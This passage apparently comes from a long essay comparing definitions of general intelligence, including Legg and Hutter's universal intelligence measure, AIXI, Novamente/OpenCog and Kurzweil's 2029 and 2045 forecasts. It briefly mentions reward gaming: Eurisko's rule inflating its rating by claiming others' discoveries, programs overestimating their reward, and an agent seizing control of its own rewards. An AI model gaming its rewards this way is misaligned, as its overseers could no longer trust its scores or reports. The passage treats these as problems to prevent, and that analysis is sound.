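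A machine doesn't need to pass the Turing test to be intelligent, because the test requires it to imitate a human, which is a separate skill. A program with no body would have trouble talking convincingly about ageing or having the flu. Goertzel and Pennachin pointed out that humans are no better at imitating machines, since nobody can impersonate even a pocket calculator without suspiciously long delays. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University who contributed a chapter to their book, argued that the alien in the film *E.T.* would certainly fail the Turing test, but that it would be strange to conclude the alien was not intelligent.

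### Four definitions and three test cases

If researchers were not aiming for human-level intelligence, they needed another way to tell whether a machine was generally intelligent. The editors let contributors use different definitions and asked only that each be clear about theirs. The differences are easiest to see by applying each definition to a chess program, a person and an ideal program with unlimited computing power.

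Since 1993, Goertzel had defined intelligence as "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments". The plurals matter because a chess program has only one goal, winning, and one environment, the board, so it is not generally intelligent however well it plays. People are generally intelligent because they can do things as different as raising children, running a shop and learning Portuguese. The most intelligent program by this definition is an ideal one called AIXI, which Marcus Hutter, another contributor, had described. It considers every program that could be producing what it observes and picks the action with the best expected result.

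Goertzel conceded that the definition is subjective, because somebody has to decide which goals and environments are complex. He and Pennachin treat breadth more precisely in the chapter on their own AI system, where they call a system fully general at complexity *N* if it can achieve any goal of complexity *N* in any environment of complexity *N*. People are fully general only when *N* is small. Most adults can learn a simple card game from its rules, even silly ones. Recognising a friend in a crowd is far more complex, and people can do it only because evolution gave them special machinery for vision. They cannot do equally complex things that evolution did not prepare them for, and the editors note that people are bad at proving randomly chosen theorems.

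Wang instead asked what makes intelligence necessary. He defined intelligence as a system's ability to adapt to its surroundings when it has "insufficient knowledge and resources". Such a system has a fixed capacity, so it can run out of memory or processing power. It works in real time, so a new task with a deadline can arrive at any moment. It is also open, so it must accept any fact or question it can express, including facts that contradict what it already believes.

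A hotel receptionist works under these conditions. Two guests arrive while she is on the phone and expect an answer within a minute. The computer shows a free room, but the cleaner has just told her there isn't one. She cannot investigate every possibility, so she makes her best guess and corrects it later if necessary. A chess program like Deep Blue also has limited memory and plays against a clock, but Wang would not call it intelligent, because nobody can tell it a new fact in the middle of a game and it does not adapt by itself.

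Wang would not call the ideal program, AIXI, intelligent either. His definition requires a system to be short of both knowledge and resources, and although AIXI may know nothing about its environment at first, it never runs short of time or memory. Goertzel and Pennachin found this unintuitive, since AIXI can solve any problem at least as well as any finite program. Wang's chapter suggests the reply that a system can be capable without being intelligent. A calculator adds two numbers more reliably than a person does and needs no intelligence to do it. People need intelligence when they have no reliable method for solving a problem or no time to use one.

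Wang also explained why he did not define intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems. If the problems must be hard for people, ordinary database software qualifies, because nobody can search a million records by hand. If they must be hard for computers, no machine can ever qualify, because a problem stops counting as hard once a computer can solve it, which is known as the AI effect.

Voss put learning first. He defined general intelligence as having the skills needed for "the ability to learn anything (in principle)". The learning must be autonomous, so that the system can explore and experiment without a teacher. It must be directed at goals, including new ones, and it must adapt when goals or surroundings change. Voss derived a list of core requirements from this:

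- senses that pick up features of a real or virtual world;
- a coherent way to store what the system learns and connect it with what it already knows;
- ways of acting that it can adjust;
- the ability to form concepts and generalise from them;
- the ability to recognise patterns that unfold over time, even in noisy or incomplete data;
- control over which data it takes in, and in how much detail, since the world always offers far more than it can use.

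A chess program fails the short definition because its makers supply nearly all of its abilities. A person meets the definition, and a dog meets it to a lesser degree. Voss regarded generality as a scale that runs from fixed reflexes through the flexible learning of higher animals to human beings, and he planned to build something at the level of an animal before attempting language. The ideal program meets the short definition better than a person does, because it could learn any pattern that a computer can describe. But it doesn't fit the last item on the list, because a program that can process everything doesn't need to select what to process.

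The editors offered "efficient intelligence", the ability to achieve intelligence with severely limited resources, as a compromise between Goertzel and Wang. In their example, one AGI program scores 500 on an IQ test for computers while running on 5,000 machines, and another scores 100 on a single machine. The second program is less intelligent but more efficient. The editors did not propose a formula for measuring efficiency.

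| Definition | Chess program | Person | Ideal program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel: achieving complex goals in complex environments | Not general, since it has one goal in one environment | General for simple problems, specialised for complex ones | As intelligent as possible |
| Wang: adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources | Not intelligent | Intelligent | Not intelligent |
| Voss: the ability to learn anything | Not general | General | General, but with no use for attention |
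| Efficient intelligence | Efficient at chess only | High | None, since it needs unlimited resources |

All four definitions give the expected answers for the chess program and the person. They disagree only about the ideal program, which has unlimited time and which nobody can build. That disagreement still affects a researcher's plans. Someone who accepts Goertzel's definition can treat the ideal program as the goal and look for approximations that need less computation, as Jürgen Schmidhuber did in his chapters of the book. Someone who accepts Wang's would consider a cut-down version of that program the wrong place to start, because Wang defines intelligence as dealing with limited resources.

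In practice the two positions are closer than they look. Goertzel and Pennachin concluded from Hutter's work that, if intelligence means maximising some function of a system's behaviour, creating AGI is basically a problem of saving time and memory. Shortages of time and memory would then be the whole difficulty even on Goertzel's definition. A bigger weakness is that none of the four definitions specifies how broad a machine's abilities must be to count as general.

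### Are people generally intelligent?

The book's editors had conceded that human intelligence is not very general. They thought people were general in principle but relied on specialised abilities for most of what they do well. Someone who is good at logic but has little feeling for other people could slowly work out why a colleague was offended, while a more sociable person would see it at once. The editors guessed that any AGI with similarly limited resources would also combine general ability with many specialised ones.

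Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then leaving Meta, took the concession much further in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as telling a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that the term really means human-level intelligence, and that humans are highly specialised. Even the best human chess players are poor by machine standards, because they lack the memory to search many possible moves. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) reports his further remark that people feel general because they are general across the problems they can imagine, though there are many they cannot imagine.

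Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, replied publicly that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he wrote that a general system with enough time, memory and data can learn anything a computer can compute, and that human brains are approximately such systems. He found it remarkable that people had invented chess and airliners with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

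LeCun and three co-authors answered two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They deny that people are universal or general. They argue that even if a brain could in theory compute anything, its limited time, memory and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Suppose a panel has ten switches and a light, and a rule determines whether the light is on for each setting of the switches. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, settings, and the light can be on or off for each, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 309 digits. A person could quickly learn a rule such as "the light is on if the third switch is up". But nearly all of the rules have no pattern, and the only way to learn one of those is to memorise 1,024 separate answers.

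The same panel illustrates the "no free lunch" theorem, which both sides of the dispute mention. If every rule is equally likely, seeing how the light behaves in 1,023 of the 1,024 settings reveals nothing about the last one, because exactly two rules fit those observations and they give opposite results for the last setting. Averaged over all the rules, no learning method can predict that result better than a coin toss, so a learner that does well on some rules must do badly on others.

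This is a good argument against universal intelligence but a weak one against general intelligence. The theorem averages over all possible worlds, and the real world is full of regularities. A learner suited to those regularities can be good at law, plumbing and chemistry. That makes it bad at learning patternless lists, but hardly anyone needs to learn those. LeCun's chess example doesn't help his case much either, because losing to a chess program shows that people are weak at chess by machine standards but is little evidence about the breadth of their abilities. A common reply, as summarised by Fast Company, is that people can be generalists without being the best at everything, especially compared with a calculator.

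Hassabis's appeal to computers in the abstract is not much better. An old laptop with enough memory and the right program can also compute anything, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. General intelligence depends on how much a system can learn within realistic limits. Goertzel's refinement describes this more accurately than either of them did, since it allows people to be fully general for simple problems and specialised for complex ones.

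The two sides are also closer than their language suggests. Goldfeder and colleagues agree that people can quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things", which is roughly what others mean by general. They want to replace AGI, which they consider impossible, with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to perform useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new tasks, since nobody could test every skill separately. This is Voss's 2002 definition with a higher standard.

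### Would specialised machines win anyway?

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his early work on digital money, made an economic objection in 2011. Modern economies depend on an extreme division of labour, and computers have taken over human mental work one piece at a time, first arithmetic, then accounting and typesetting. Each program does its own job far better than any person but is useless for anything else. Szabo expected this to continue, and thought specialised machines would easily beat a general intelligence in the marketplace even if somebody built one.

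Goldfeder and colleagues make a similar case with more recent examples. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, succeeded because its designers focused on that task. Training one network on several tasks can make it worse at each if the tasks compete for the same capacity. They therefore doubt that an AI that had to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry would match a specialized system at either.

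Voss had accepted in 2002 that a general machine would be less efficient at any single task than a specialised program, but he argued that this comparison leaves out the cost of making the specialised programs. For each new task, somebody has to design a program, test it, and rewrite it when conditions change. Voss saw an "inexhaustible demand" for machines to help with complex work, and thought that cost, delay and unreliability kept specialised systems from meeting most of it. With AGI, the designers would solve the problem of learning once, and customers would train the system instead of programming it.

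Suppose a company has a thousand small office tasks, and automating each one perfectly would save £10,000 a year. A specialised program for one task costs £100,000 to develop and lasts five years, so it would save only £50,000 and isn't worth building. A general system costs £2 million a year and does each task only 60 per cent as well as a specialised program would, but across all thousand tasks it saves £6 million a year. Szabo's argument therefore holds for tasks valuable enough to justify their own program, such as protein folding, but not for the much larger number that aren't.

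The division of labour among humans also supports the case for a general machine more than Szabo acknowledged. An accountant and a surgeon do very different jobs with the same kind of brain, and either could have trained for the other's profession. They also use specialised tools without having to outperform them. In the same way, an AGI that needed to play chess could run a chess program, or write one if it could program well enough.

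Szabo thought machine learning would stay limited because it worked only where a computer could accurately simulate the environment. AlphaZero, which had a perfect simulation of chess, fits that description, but large language models learned mostly from text that people had already written. Companies now sell a single model for a very wide range of work, and these sales count against the strong form of Szabo's prediction, though not against specialisation itself. Some of these models send each input to specialised parts of the network, which Goldfeder and colleagues count as evidence for their side. But the editors of the 2007 book had expected AGI to need this kind of specialisation within one system.

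### Novamente and OpenCog

Goertzel and Pennachin were also trying to build an AGI, which they called Novamente. It followed Webmind, which Goertzel's New York company had worked on until 2001. Novamente drew on many existing AI methods. They all worked in one shared network of knowledge, where each could use and change what the others were doing, rather than as separate programs that exchanged only finished results. Of the roughly two dozen processes in the design, about a quarter were forms of logical reasoning. Others looked for patterns, evolved small programs by trial and selection, or determined which knowledge the system should focus on.

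Ordinary logic can combine "all sparrows are birds" with "all birds have feathers", but it has trouble with "most" and "usually". Novamente's logic attached probabilities to such statements. Suppose that 80 per cent of the restaurants in Bridge Street are Italian, and 90 per cent of the Italian restaurants in town serve pizza. To estimate how many restaurants in Bridge Street serve pizza, the system also needs to know that 20 per cent of all restaurants in town are Italian and 30 per cent of all restaurants serve pizza. It then works as follows:

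1. Italian restaurants that serve pizza make up 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 of the restaurants in town.
2. Other restaurants that serve pizza must make up 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12. Since 0.80 of all restaurants are not Italian, 0.12 ÷ 0.80 = 15 per cent of those serve pizza.
3. For Bridge Street, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.75, or 75 per cent.

The calculation assumes that restaurants in Bridge Street are typical of their kind. That could be wrong, so the system must be able to revise the answer when it learns more.

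Goertzel and Pennachin believed that software alone could not produce AGI and that a system would have to learn to think by dealing with people, as a child does. So they did not expect the finished program to be very intelligent at first. They designed a drawing program in which a teacher and Novamente could both draw shapes and talk about them, and a virtual world where Novamente would control simulated characters. In the book, they wrote that they had built about 25 per cent of the design and estimated that the rest would take one or two years, after which the teaching would begin.

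Meanwhile, the unfinished Novamente system was used for paid work. A start-up called Biomind used it to look for patterns in data on genes and proteins, and the team also applied it to understanding text for national security. The editors admitted that such use did not let Novamente develop "anywhere near its maximum level of general intelligence", because people had given it fixed procedures for one purpose. By their own standard, then, its practical successes were narrow AI. Voss and Jovanović later called this the "narrow AI trap", in which developers under pressure to show quick results use their own intelligence to solve the customer's problem instead of building a machine that could have solved it.

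Novamente also controlled animals in virtual worlds. In Second Life, where players meet online as animated characters, a player could teach a virtual dog to fetch by acting out the trick and then rewarding the dog's attempts to copy it. The dog learned tricks that nobody had programmed individually, a small example of the learning Voss had asked for, but it could learn little beyond simple physical behaviour.

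In 2008 Goertzel and his colleagues released part of the Novamente code as the starting point for OpenCog, an open-source project that the Singularity Institute supported. OpenCog kept Novamente's shared network and probabilistic logic. Researchers used it to control characters in video games, and Hanson Robotics used it for some of the conversation of its humanoid robot Sophia. It never became a system that could learn one subject after another and get better at learning. Goertzel's team eventually started again with a new version, OpenCog Hyperon, which still combines several AI methods in one network and now includes language models.

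## A mathematical definition of general intelligence

Goertzel's definition of intelligence required someone to decide which goals and environments were complex. Hutter and his doctoral student Legg tried to make that decision unnecessary. They collected about 70 definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and, in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), reduced them to one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed each part of that definition mathematically.

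### Agents, environments and rewards

Legg and Hutter's definition has an agent, which acts, and an environment, which is everything the agent interacts with. At each step, the agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing. Legg and Hutter chose rewards because a general definition shouldn't assume that a machine understands words. Nobody can explain a task to a dog in words, for example, but a trainer can give it a biscuit when it does the right thing, and the dog has to work out what the right thing was.

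One of their examples is a game with two coins. The agent guesses whether a toss will produce zero, one or two heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses one head wins half the time, and no other strategy does better. If the coins are heavily biased towards heads, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and start guessing two.

The formula uses *V*(π, μ) for the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter require the rewards in any environment to add up to no more than 1, so *V* lies between 0 and 1. Within that limit, an environment can give its rewards early or late, so they need no separate rule for how much an agent should prefer early rewards to later ones.

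Legg and Hutter took the "wide range of environments" to be every environment that a computer program can simulate. This covers chess, the coin game and, as far as anyone knows, the physical universe. There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all count equally, and Legg and Hutter needed a principled way to weight them.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the formula

They weighted environments by simplicity, using a measure called Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity *K* of something is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low *K*, because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a *K* of about a trillion, because the tosses have no pattern to exploit and the program has to contain the whole record. The *K* of an environment is the length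 of the shortest program that simulates it.

The Legg-Hutter measure of an agent's intelligence, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ. For each environment, the formula takes the agent's expected reward, *V*(π, μ), and multiplies it by a weight, 2^(−*K*(μ)), that halves with every extra bit of complexity. An environment of 5 bits gets a weight of 1/32, which is also the chance of producing its program by tossing a coin five times.

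Legg and Hutter justified these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best one. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of *k*, but then gives 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer, so they already reward people for preferring simple explanations. Giving simple environments more weight likewise gives a higher score to machines that expect simple environments.

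The "no free lunch" theorem doesn't apply to the measure, because the weights make some environments count more than others. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to measure intelligence by decisions across many environments, but rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor to justify the weights. The objection has some force, since people's preference for 10 over 58 doesn't establish that each extra bit should halve an environment's importance.

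### A specialist, a generalist and a button-presser

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 5 and 8 bits. In the 2-bit environment, the agent gets its reward by pressing the same button every time. In the 5-bit one it has to alternate between two buttons, and in the 8-bit one it has to follow a longer pattern. The bit counts are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

| Agent | *V* at 2 bits (weight 1/4) | *V* at 5 bits (weight 1/32) | *V* at 8 bits (weight 1/256) | Υ |
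|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.004 |
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.143 |
| Button-presser | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The generalist scores more than 36 times as high as the specialist, as anyone who wanted to exclude chess programs would hope. For this reason, Legg and Hutter gave Deep Blue a very low score, below that of a simple program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation. If the shortest program that simulates chess is 1,000 bits long, the weight of chess is about 10⁻³⁰¹, and playing it perfectly adds practically nothing to the score.

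But the button-presser scores higher than both because the one thing it can do is very simple. The formula does not reward breadth in itself. Even an agent that was perfect in both of the harder environments but failed completely in the easiest would score only 0.035, about a seventh of the button-presser's score.

The full measure is less lopsided than this example, because there are far more complex environments than simple ones. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) generated environments by writing random programs in a small language. After they discarded the unusable ones, more than 60 per cent of the remaining programs were over ten symbols long. An agent that could only press one button would therefore miss most of the available reward.

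The example is also artificial because a learner that can discover an 8-bit pattern will usually discover a 2-bit one too. Legg and Hutter show this with a series of agents, each of which can do everything the previous one could. They start with the simple table-keeping program and give it a memory of its last two actions, so that it can learn to alternate between buttons. They then let it look two steps ahead. In one game, resting at the bottom of a playground slide gives a small reward, climbing gives none, and sliding down gives a much larger one. A program that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, whereas one that looks two steps ahead climbs. Each agent scores higher than the one before it.

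The measure ranks two agents sensibly when one is a more capable version of the other. But when they have different strengths, the ranking depends heavily on which environments have short programs, and a person might reasonably disagree with it.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The agent with the highest possible Υ is AIXI. Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, first described it in 2000, and he and Legg later derived their measure from it. AIXI chooses each action as follows:

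1. It finds every program that would have produced exactly the observations and rewards it has received so far, given the actions it took.
2. It gives each program *q* a weight of 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), where ℓ(*q*) is the length of the program in bits.
3. For every possible plan, it works out how much reward the plan would bring if *q* were the true environment, multiplies this by the weight of *q*, and adds up the results for all the programs.
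4. It takes the first action of the plan with the highest total, receives the next observation and reward, and starts again.

Suppose only two programs are possible, a 2-bit program that rewards pressing the left button and a 5-bit program that rewards pressing the right button. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/32, so AIXI considers the 2-bit program eight times as likely and presses the left button. If it gets no reward, it rules out that program and presses the right button from then on. AIXI needs no special instruction to explore, because if trying something would teach it enough to raise its later rewards, the plan that includes the experiment gets the highest total.

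AIXI has the best expected result averaged over all environments with these weights, but it can still do badly in a particular one. In Legg and Hutter's example, somebody lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" The player gets the note by answering yes and loses it by answering no. After a dozen notes, any intelligent player would say yes every time, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might survive.

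In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) suggested AIXI as a precise statement of the whole problem of AI, not as a program to run. He pointed out that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but would not by itself produce a machine that could drive a car, because nobody had stated precisely what problem the driver has to solve.

He also designed a version that a computer could run in principle, called AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps to choose an action. Each program suggests an action and estimates how much reward it will get. AIXI*tl* runs all the programs and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate. A program could therefore be chosen because it overestimated its reward, much as one of Eurisko's rules got a high rating by crediting itself with other rules' discoveries. Hutter prevented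 this by admitting only programs with a mathematical proof that they never overestimate their reward. AIXI*tl* finds the proofs beforehand by checking every possible proof up to a set length.

The result is at least as good, by Hutter's standard, as any other program within the limits that has such a proof. But each action takes about *t* × 2^*l* steps. If *l* is 100 bits, enough for about twelve letters of text, there are up to 10³⁰ programs to run. A computer that ran a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years to choose one action, and the search for proofs would take far longer.

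### Can anyone compute the score?

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because nobody can calculate *K* in general. To prove that a 50-bit program is the shortest one for some environment, someone would have to rule out all the shorter ones. Some of those run forever, and there is no general method for telling which.

Legg and Hutter replied that a definition differs from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, though nobody can check for every pattern. If they defined it as one that passes a fixed list of tests, somebody could construct a patterned sequence that passes them all. Legg and Hutter thought it better to define the ideal cleanly and then improve the tests. This is a good defence of the definition, but it leaves open whether any practical test comes close to it.

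In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness built a test that approximates the measure. They used a programming language with only eight symbols and added a ninth that produces random numbers. Their test writes a program at random, lets the agent interact with it for up to 100,000 turns, and records the average reward. Short programs turn up more often than long ones, so simpler programs get more weight without anyone calculating *K*. The test runs each program twice, the second time with rewards and penalties swapped, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

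Legg and Veness tried most of their agents on 10,000 programs each. On the longest trials, the scores were in the order they expected. Random action scored lowest, followed by a program that tracked only the average reward for each action, then several standard learning algorithms, and an approximation of AIXI scored highest. On short trials the AIXI approximation did worse, because it learned slowly.

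Veness, Ng and colleagues had built that agent in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) by replacing both of AIXI's impossible steps. To predict, the agent combines models that use at most the last 96 bits of its experience, instead of considering every program. To plan, it samples some possible futures instead of working through them all. Starting with no knowledge of the rules, it learned to play small games, including noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker and a maze. The largest test was a Pac-Man game in which it could not see the whole maze.

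The program took about half a million turns to learn to play noughts and crosses nearly perfectly against an opponent who moved at random, and five million to do so in the poker game. Veness and colleagues also set its memory and how far it looked ahead separately for each game. In Yudkowsky's terms, the program was generic but not general. Still, it was the first evidence that the theory could guide the design of a working program.

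None of these scores can be compared with a person's. Legg and Hutter admitted that they did not know how well people would do, and wondered whether some learning algorithms might score higher, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. Legg and Veness mention a related test, using small environments that changed at random, in which people did no better than a simple learning algorithm. They suspected that random patterns suit algorithms better than people. If people might score lower on a test of general intelligence than a short program that keeps a table, it is not clear that the test measures what the singularitarians wanted to build.

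### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or on what Legg and Hutter call the reference machine that runs it. Switching languages changes *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one into the other. A difference of a thousand bits hardly matters for a string with a *K* of a trillion. But *K* is an exponent in the formula for Υ, so the same difference can multiply or divide a weight by 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

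A difference of six bits is enough to reverse the scores in the example above. If the 8-bit environment needs 2 bits in another language and the 2-bit environment needs 8, the specialist scores 0.25 and the button-presser 0.004.

Legg and Hutter knew about the problem in 2007, but expected the choice among simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this is not guaranteed. In one of their example worlds, the agent's first action decides whether it gets full reward forever or none. A legitimate set of weights can give this world 0.999 of the total weight. Any agent that takes the right first action then scores above 0.999, and any other agent scores below 0.001, regardless of what else it can do. For any version of AIXI, they can choose the world so that AIXI's first action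 is the wrong one.

They also prove that for any behaviour a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, some choice of weights brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI itself goes wrong if it starts with such weights. If they make it nearly certain that any departure from a fixed routine means no reward ever again, AIXI will keep to the routine as long as it yields a little reward, and so will never discover that it was mistaken. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives weights that stop AIXI*tl* from taking any action.

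One reply is that these weights are contrived and that ordinary languages behave better. Legg and Veness found the same general pattern of results after several small changes to their language, and pointed out that it was the first and only one they had tried. But small changes to one language are weak evidence about others. Legg and Veness also repeated a suggestion to let agents practise on sample environments before the test, so that AIXI would score well on any reference machine. Leike and Hutter report that an attempt to single out a natural reference machine mathematically had failed. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine does not help either, because somebody has to choose the standard.

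I think the measure is precise once someone has chosen a language, but that choice largely determines what counts as complex, which Goertzel had left to people's judgement.

### Resources and understanding

Υ does not depend on how much computation an agent uses, which is Wang's main objection to calling AIXI intelligent. Hutter illustrates what unlimited computation allows with a code that banks have long used to protect messages. The code is secure only because finding the prime factors of a very large number takes so long. The instruction to find them is short, so AIXI would have almost nothing to learn and would read the messages easily.

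Legg and Hutter answered that people do not normally judge intelligence by the resources behind it. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. They added that their measure does reward learning from little data, since an agent that learns quickly collects more reward. The AI researcher François Chollet later based a rival measure on that kind of efficiency. The rat example is a good argument for keeping computation out of the meaning of "intelligence", but it is less useful to an engineer, who has to choose between designs that can run on an actual computer.

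The measure also does not test whether an agent understands what it is doing. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table, and argued that it would not be intelligent however well it talked. Leike and Hutter's results include a precise version of this, in which an agent that looks up AIXI's actions in a table for a long enough initial period, and acts arbitrarily afterwards, can come as close as desired to AIXI's score.

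Legg and Hutter accepted the consequence, saying they did not care how a machine achieved a high score. They gave Searle the same answer: if understanding affects performance in some environment, Υ already accounts for it, and if it makes no measurable difference, it does not matter for their purpose. Their measure therefore fits Kurzweil's sense of "strong AI" rather than Searle's, though their answer does not refute Searle.

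### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has changed the theory more than the formula. One weakness, which Legg and Hutter had noticed, was that an agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum forever. They compared this to a person taking drugs. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to a general class of utility functions, which can assign a value to an agent's whole history of actions and observations.

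Another weakness is that AIXI cannot consider a world that contains itself or another AIXI, because it assumes that a computer can simulate its environment, and no computer can run AIXI. This is a problem for a theory of agents that might have to deal with their equals. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a version in which agents are part of the environment and can reason about one another. It also notes that extra exploration can reduce the problem of bad weights. Leike and Hutter had warned that exploring enough to be safe from bad weights may require an agent to try things it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous.

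Hutter and Legg returned to their measure in *From AGI to ASI*, written with twelve colleagues in 2026. They use it as an informal basis for treating intelligence as a continuum with AIXI as the upper limit, and say they do not apply it literally. They argue that because AIXI is a method of learning, it should be compared with the procedure that trains a language model rather than with the finished model. Comparing AIXI with a finished model would require first giving AIXI the same training data.

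The paper suggests a connection between the theory and present systems. Predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it, so training a network on a huge amount of text can be seen as a limited approximation of AIXI's search for short programs. Adding planning to such a predictor would roughly follow AIXI's design. The paper acknowledges that the argument is incomplete and that this theory did not drive most of modern AI. It also considers restricting the measure to tasks of present and future human interest, or giving those tasks more weight. That would make the score more relevant to people, but somebody would again have to decide which tasks to include.

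## Kurzweil's strong AI and the Turing test wager

Kurzweil held that a machine reaches the human level when it passes the Turing test. A few people with keyboards can run this test, whereas nobody can calculate a score with Legg and Hutter's measure. Kurzweil's definition reached far more readers than the others, mainly through *The Singularity Is Near*, and he backed it with a bet that runs until the end of 2029.

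### Human-level machines in 2029, the singularity in 2045

In the 2005 book, Kurzweil used "strong AI" to mean machine intelligence that matches or exceeds human intelligence. He didn't expect it to stay at the human level for long, because a machine that can read as well as a person can also read a whole library, remember it accurately and copy what it has learned to other machines in seconds.

Kurzweil chose the Turing test because he thought ordinary language draws on everything a person knows. If a judge asks why a joke at a funeral might comfort one mourner and offend another, a good answer requires some knowledge of grief, families and timing. He did not believe simple tricks could help a machine pass hours of such questioning, though they might fool a careless judge for a few minutes.

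Turing noticed that a machine better than people at arithmetic would have to hide this to pass his test. Kurzweil agreed in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) that an AI would have to make itself seem less capable. He therefore thinks that when a machine passes, it will have caught up with people in the last areas where they were ahead, and will already be far ahead of them in others.

Kurzweil predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. The sixteen-year gap sets him apart from Vinge, who expected much more intelligent machines to follow human-level ones shortly. Kurzweil's singularity requires machine intelligence to far exceed humanity's combined intelligence, so one machine as intelligent as one person falls far short. He kept both dates in 2024. By then he was describing 2045 as the time when people will have expanded their minds millions of times over by connecting their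 brains to computers.

### The arithmetic behind the dates

Kurzweil first estimated how much computation a brain does by scaling up from small parts that researchers had modelled. The roboticist Hans Moravec had calculated that a program would need about a billion operations per second to detect edges and movement as well as the retina does. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the nerve tissue that does this job, so scaling up by weight gives 7.5 × 10¹³ operations per second, or roughly 10¹⁴. Estimates from other parts of the brain were higher, and Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ to be cautious. At that rate, the brains of ten billion people would together perform 10²⁶ operations per second.

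A research group that studies AI forecasts pieced together the rest of the calculation in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015):

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second.
2. By 2030 the world will spend about $10¹² a year on computation, which is a billion times $1,000. The capacity it adds each year will therefore be about 10²⁶ computations per second, as much as all human brains together.
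3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ computations per second. The capacity added in a year will then be 10³⁵, a billion times that of all human brains.
4. Only this second level is a profound enough change to count as the singularity.

The last step is the weakest. AI Impacts could find no reason why the singularity should need a billion times the capacity of humanity, when matching it in the early 2030s would presumably be disruptive too. A different multiple would give a different year. The third step also requires very fast progress, because going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ between 2032 and 2045 takes thirty doublings, or one about every five months. Kurzweil expected this because he thought the doubling time was shrinking, from three years at the start of the twentieth century to about one year in 2005.

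Kurzweil's 2029 forecast depends on both hardware and software, and he wrote that the software was more critical. He expected to get it by reverse-engineering the brain. He argued that the resolution of brain scanners and the amount of data they produced were both doubling every year. He also argued that researchers were quickly turning the data into working models of brain regions, so by the late 2020s they would understand the principles of the whole brain well enough to program them. AI Impacts objected that he never used this progress to estimate how many years of work remained, so he had no basis for concluding that the software would be ready when the hardware was.

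### Which steps held up

Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ operations per second for the brain is still reasonable. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, reviewed the methods for making such estimates and thought that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second would probably be enough to match the brain's performance. Kurzweil's figure lies within that range, but the range spans a factor of 10,000, so this is only weak evidence for his estimate.

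Computing became cheaper, but more slowly than Kurzweil forecast. In 2005 he expected $1,000 to buy the 10¹⁶ operations per second of a human brain by about 2020. In his 2024 book, he put the best value available in 2023 at 130 billion operations per second per dollar. That is 1.3 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000, less than a seventieth of the forecast. Two researchers at Epoch AI compared 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ operations per second in about 2047 rather than the early 2030s.

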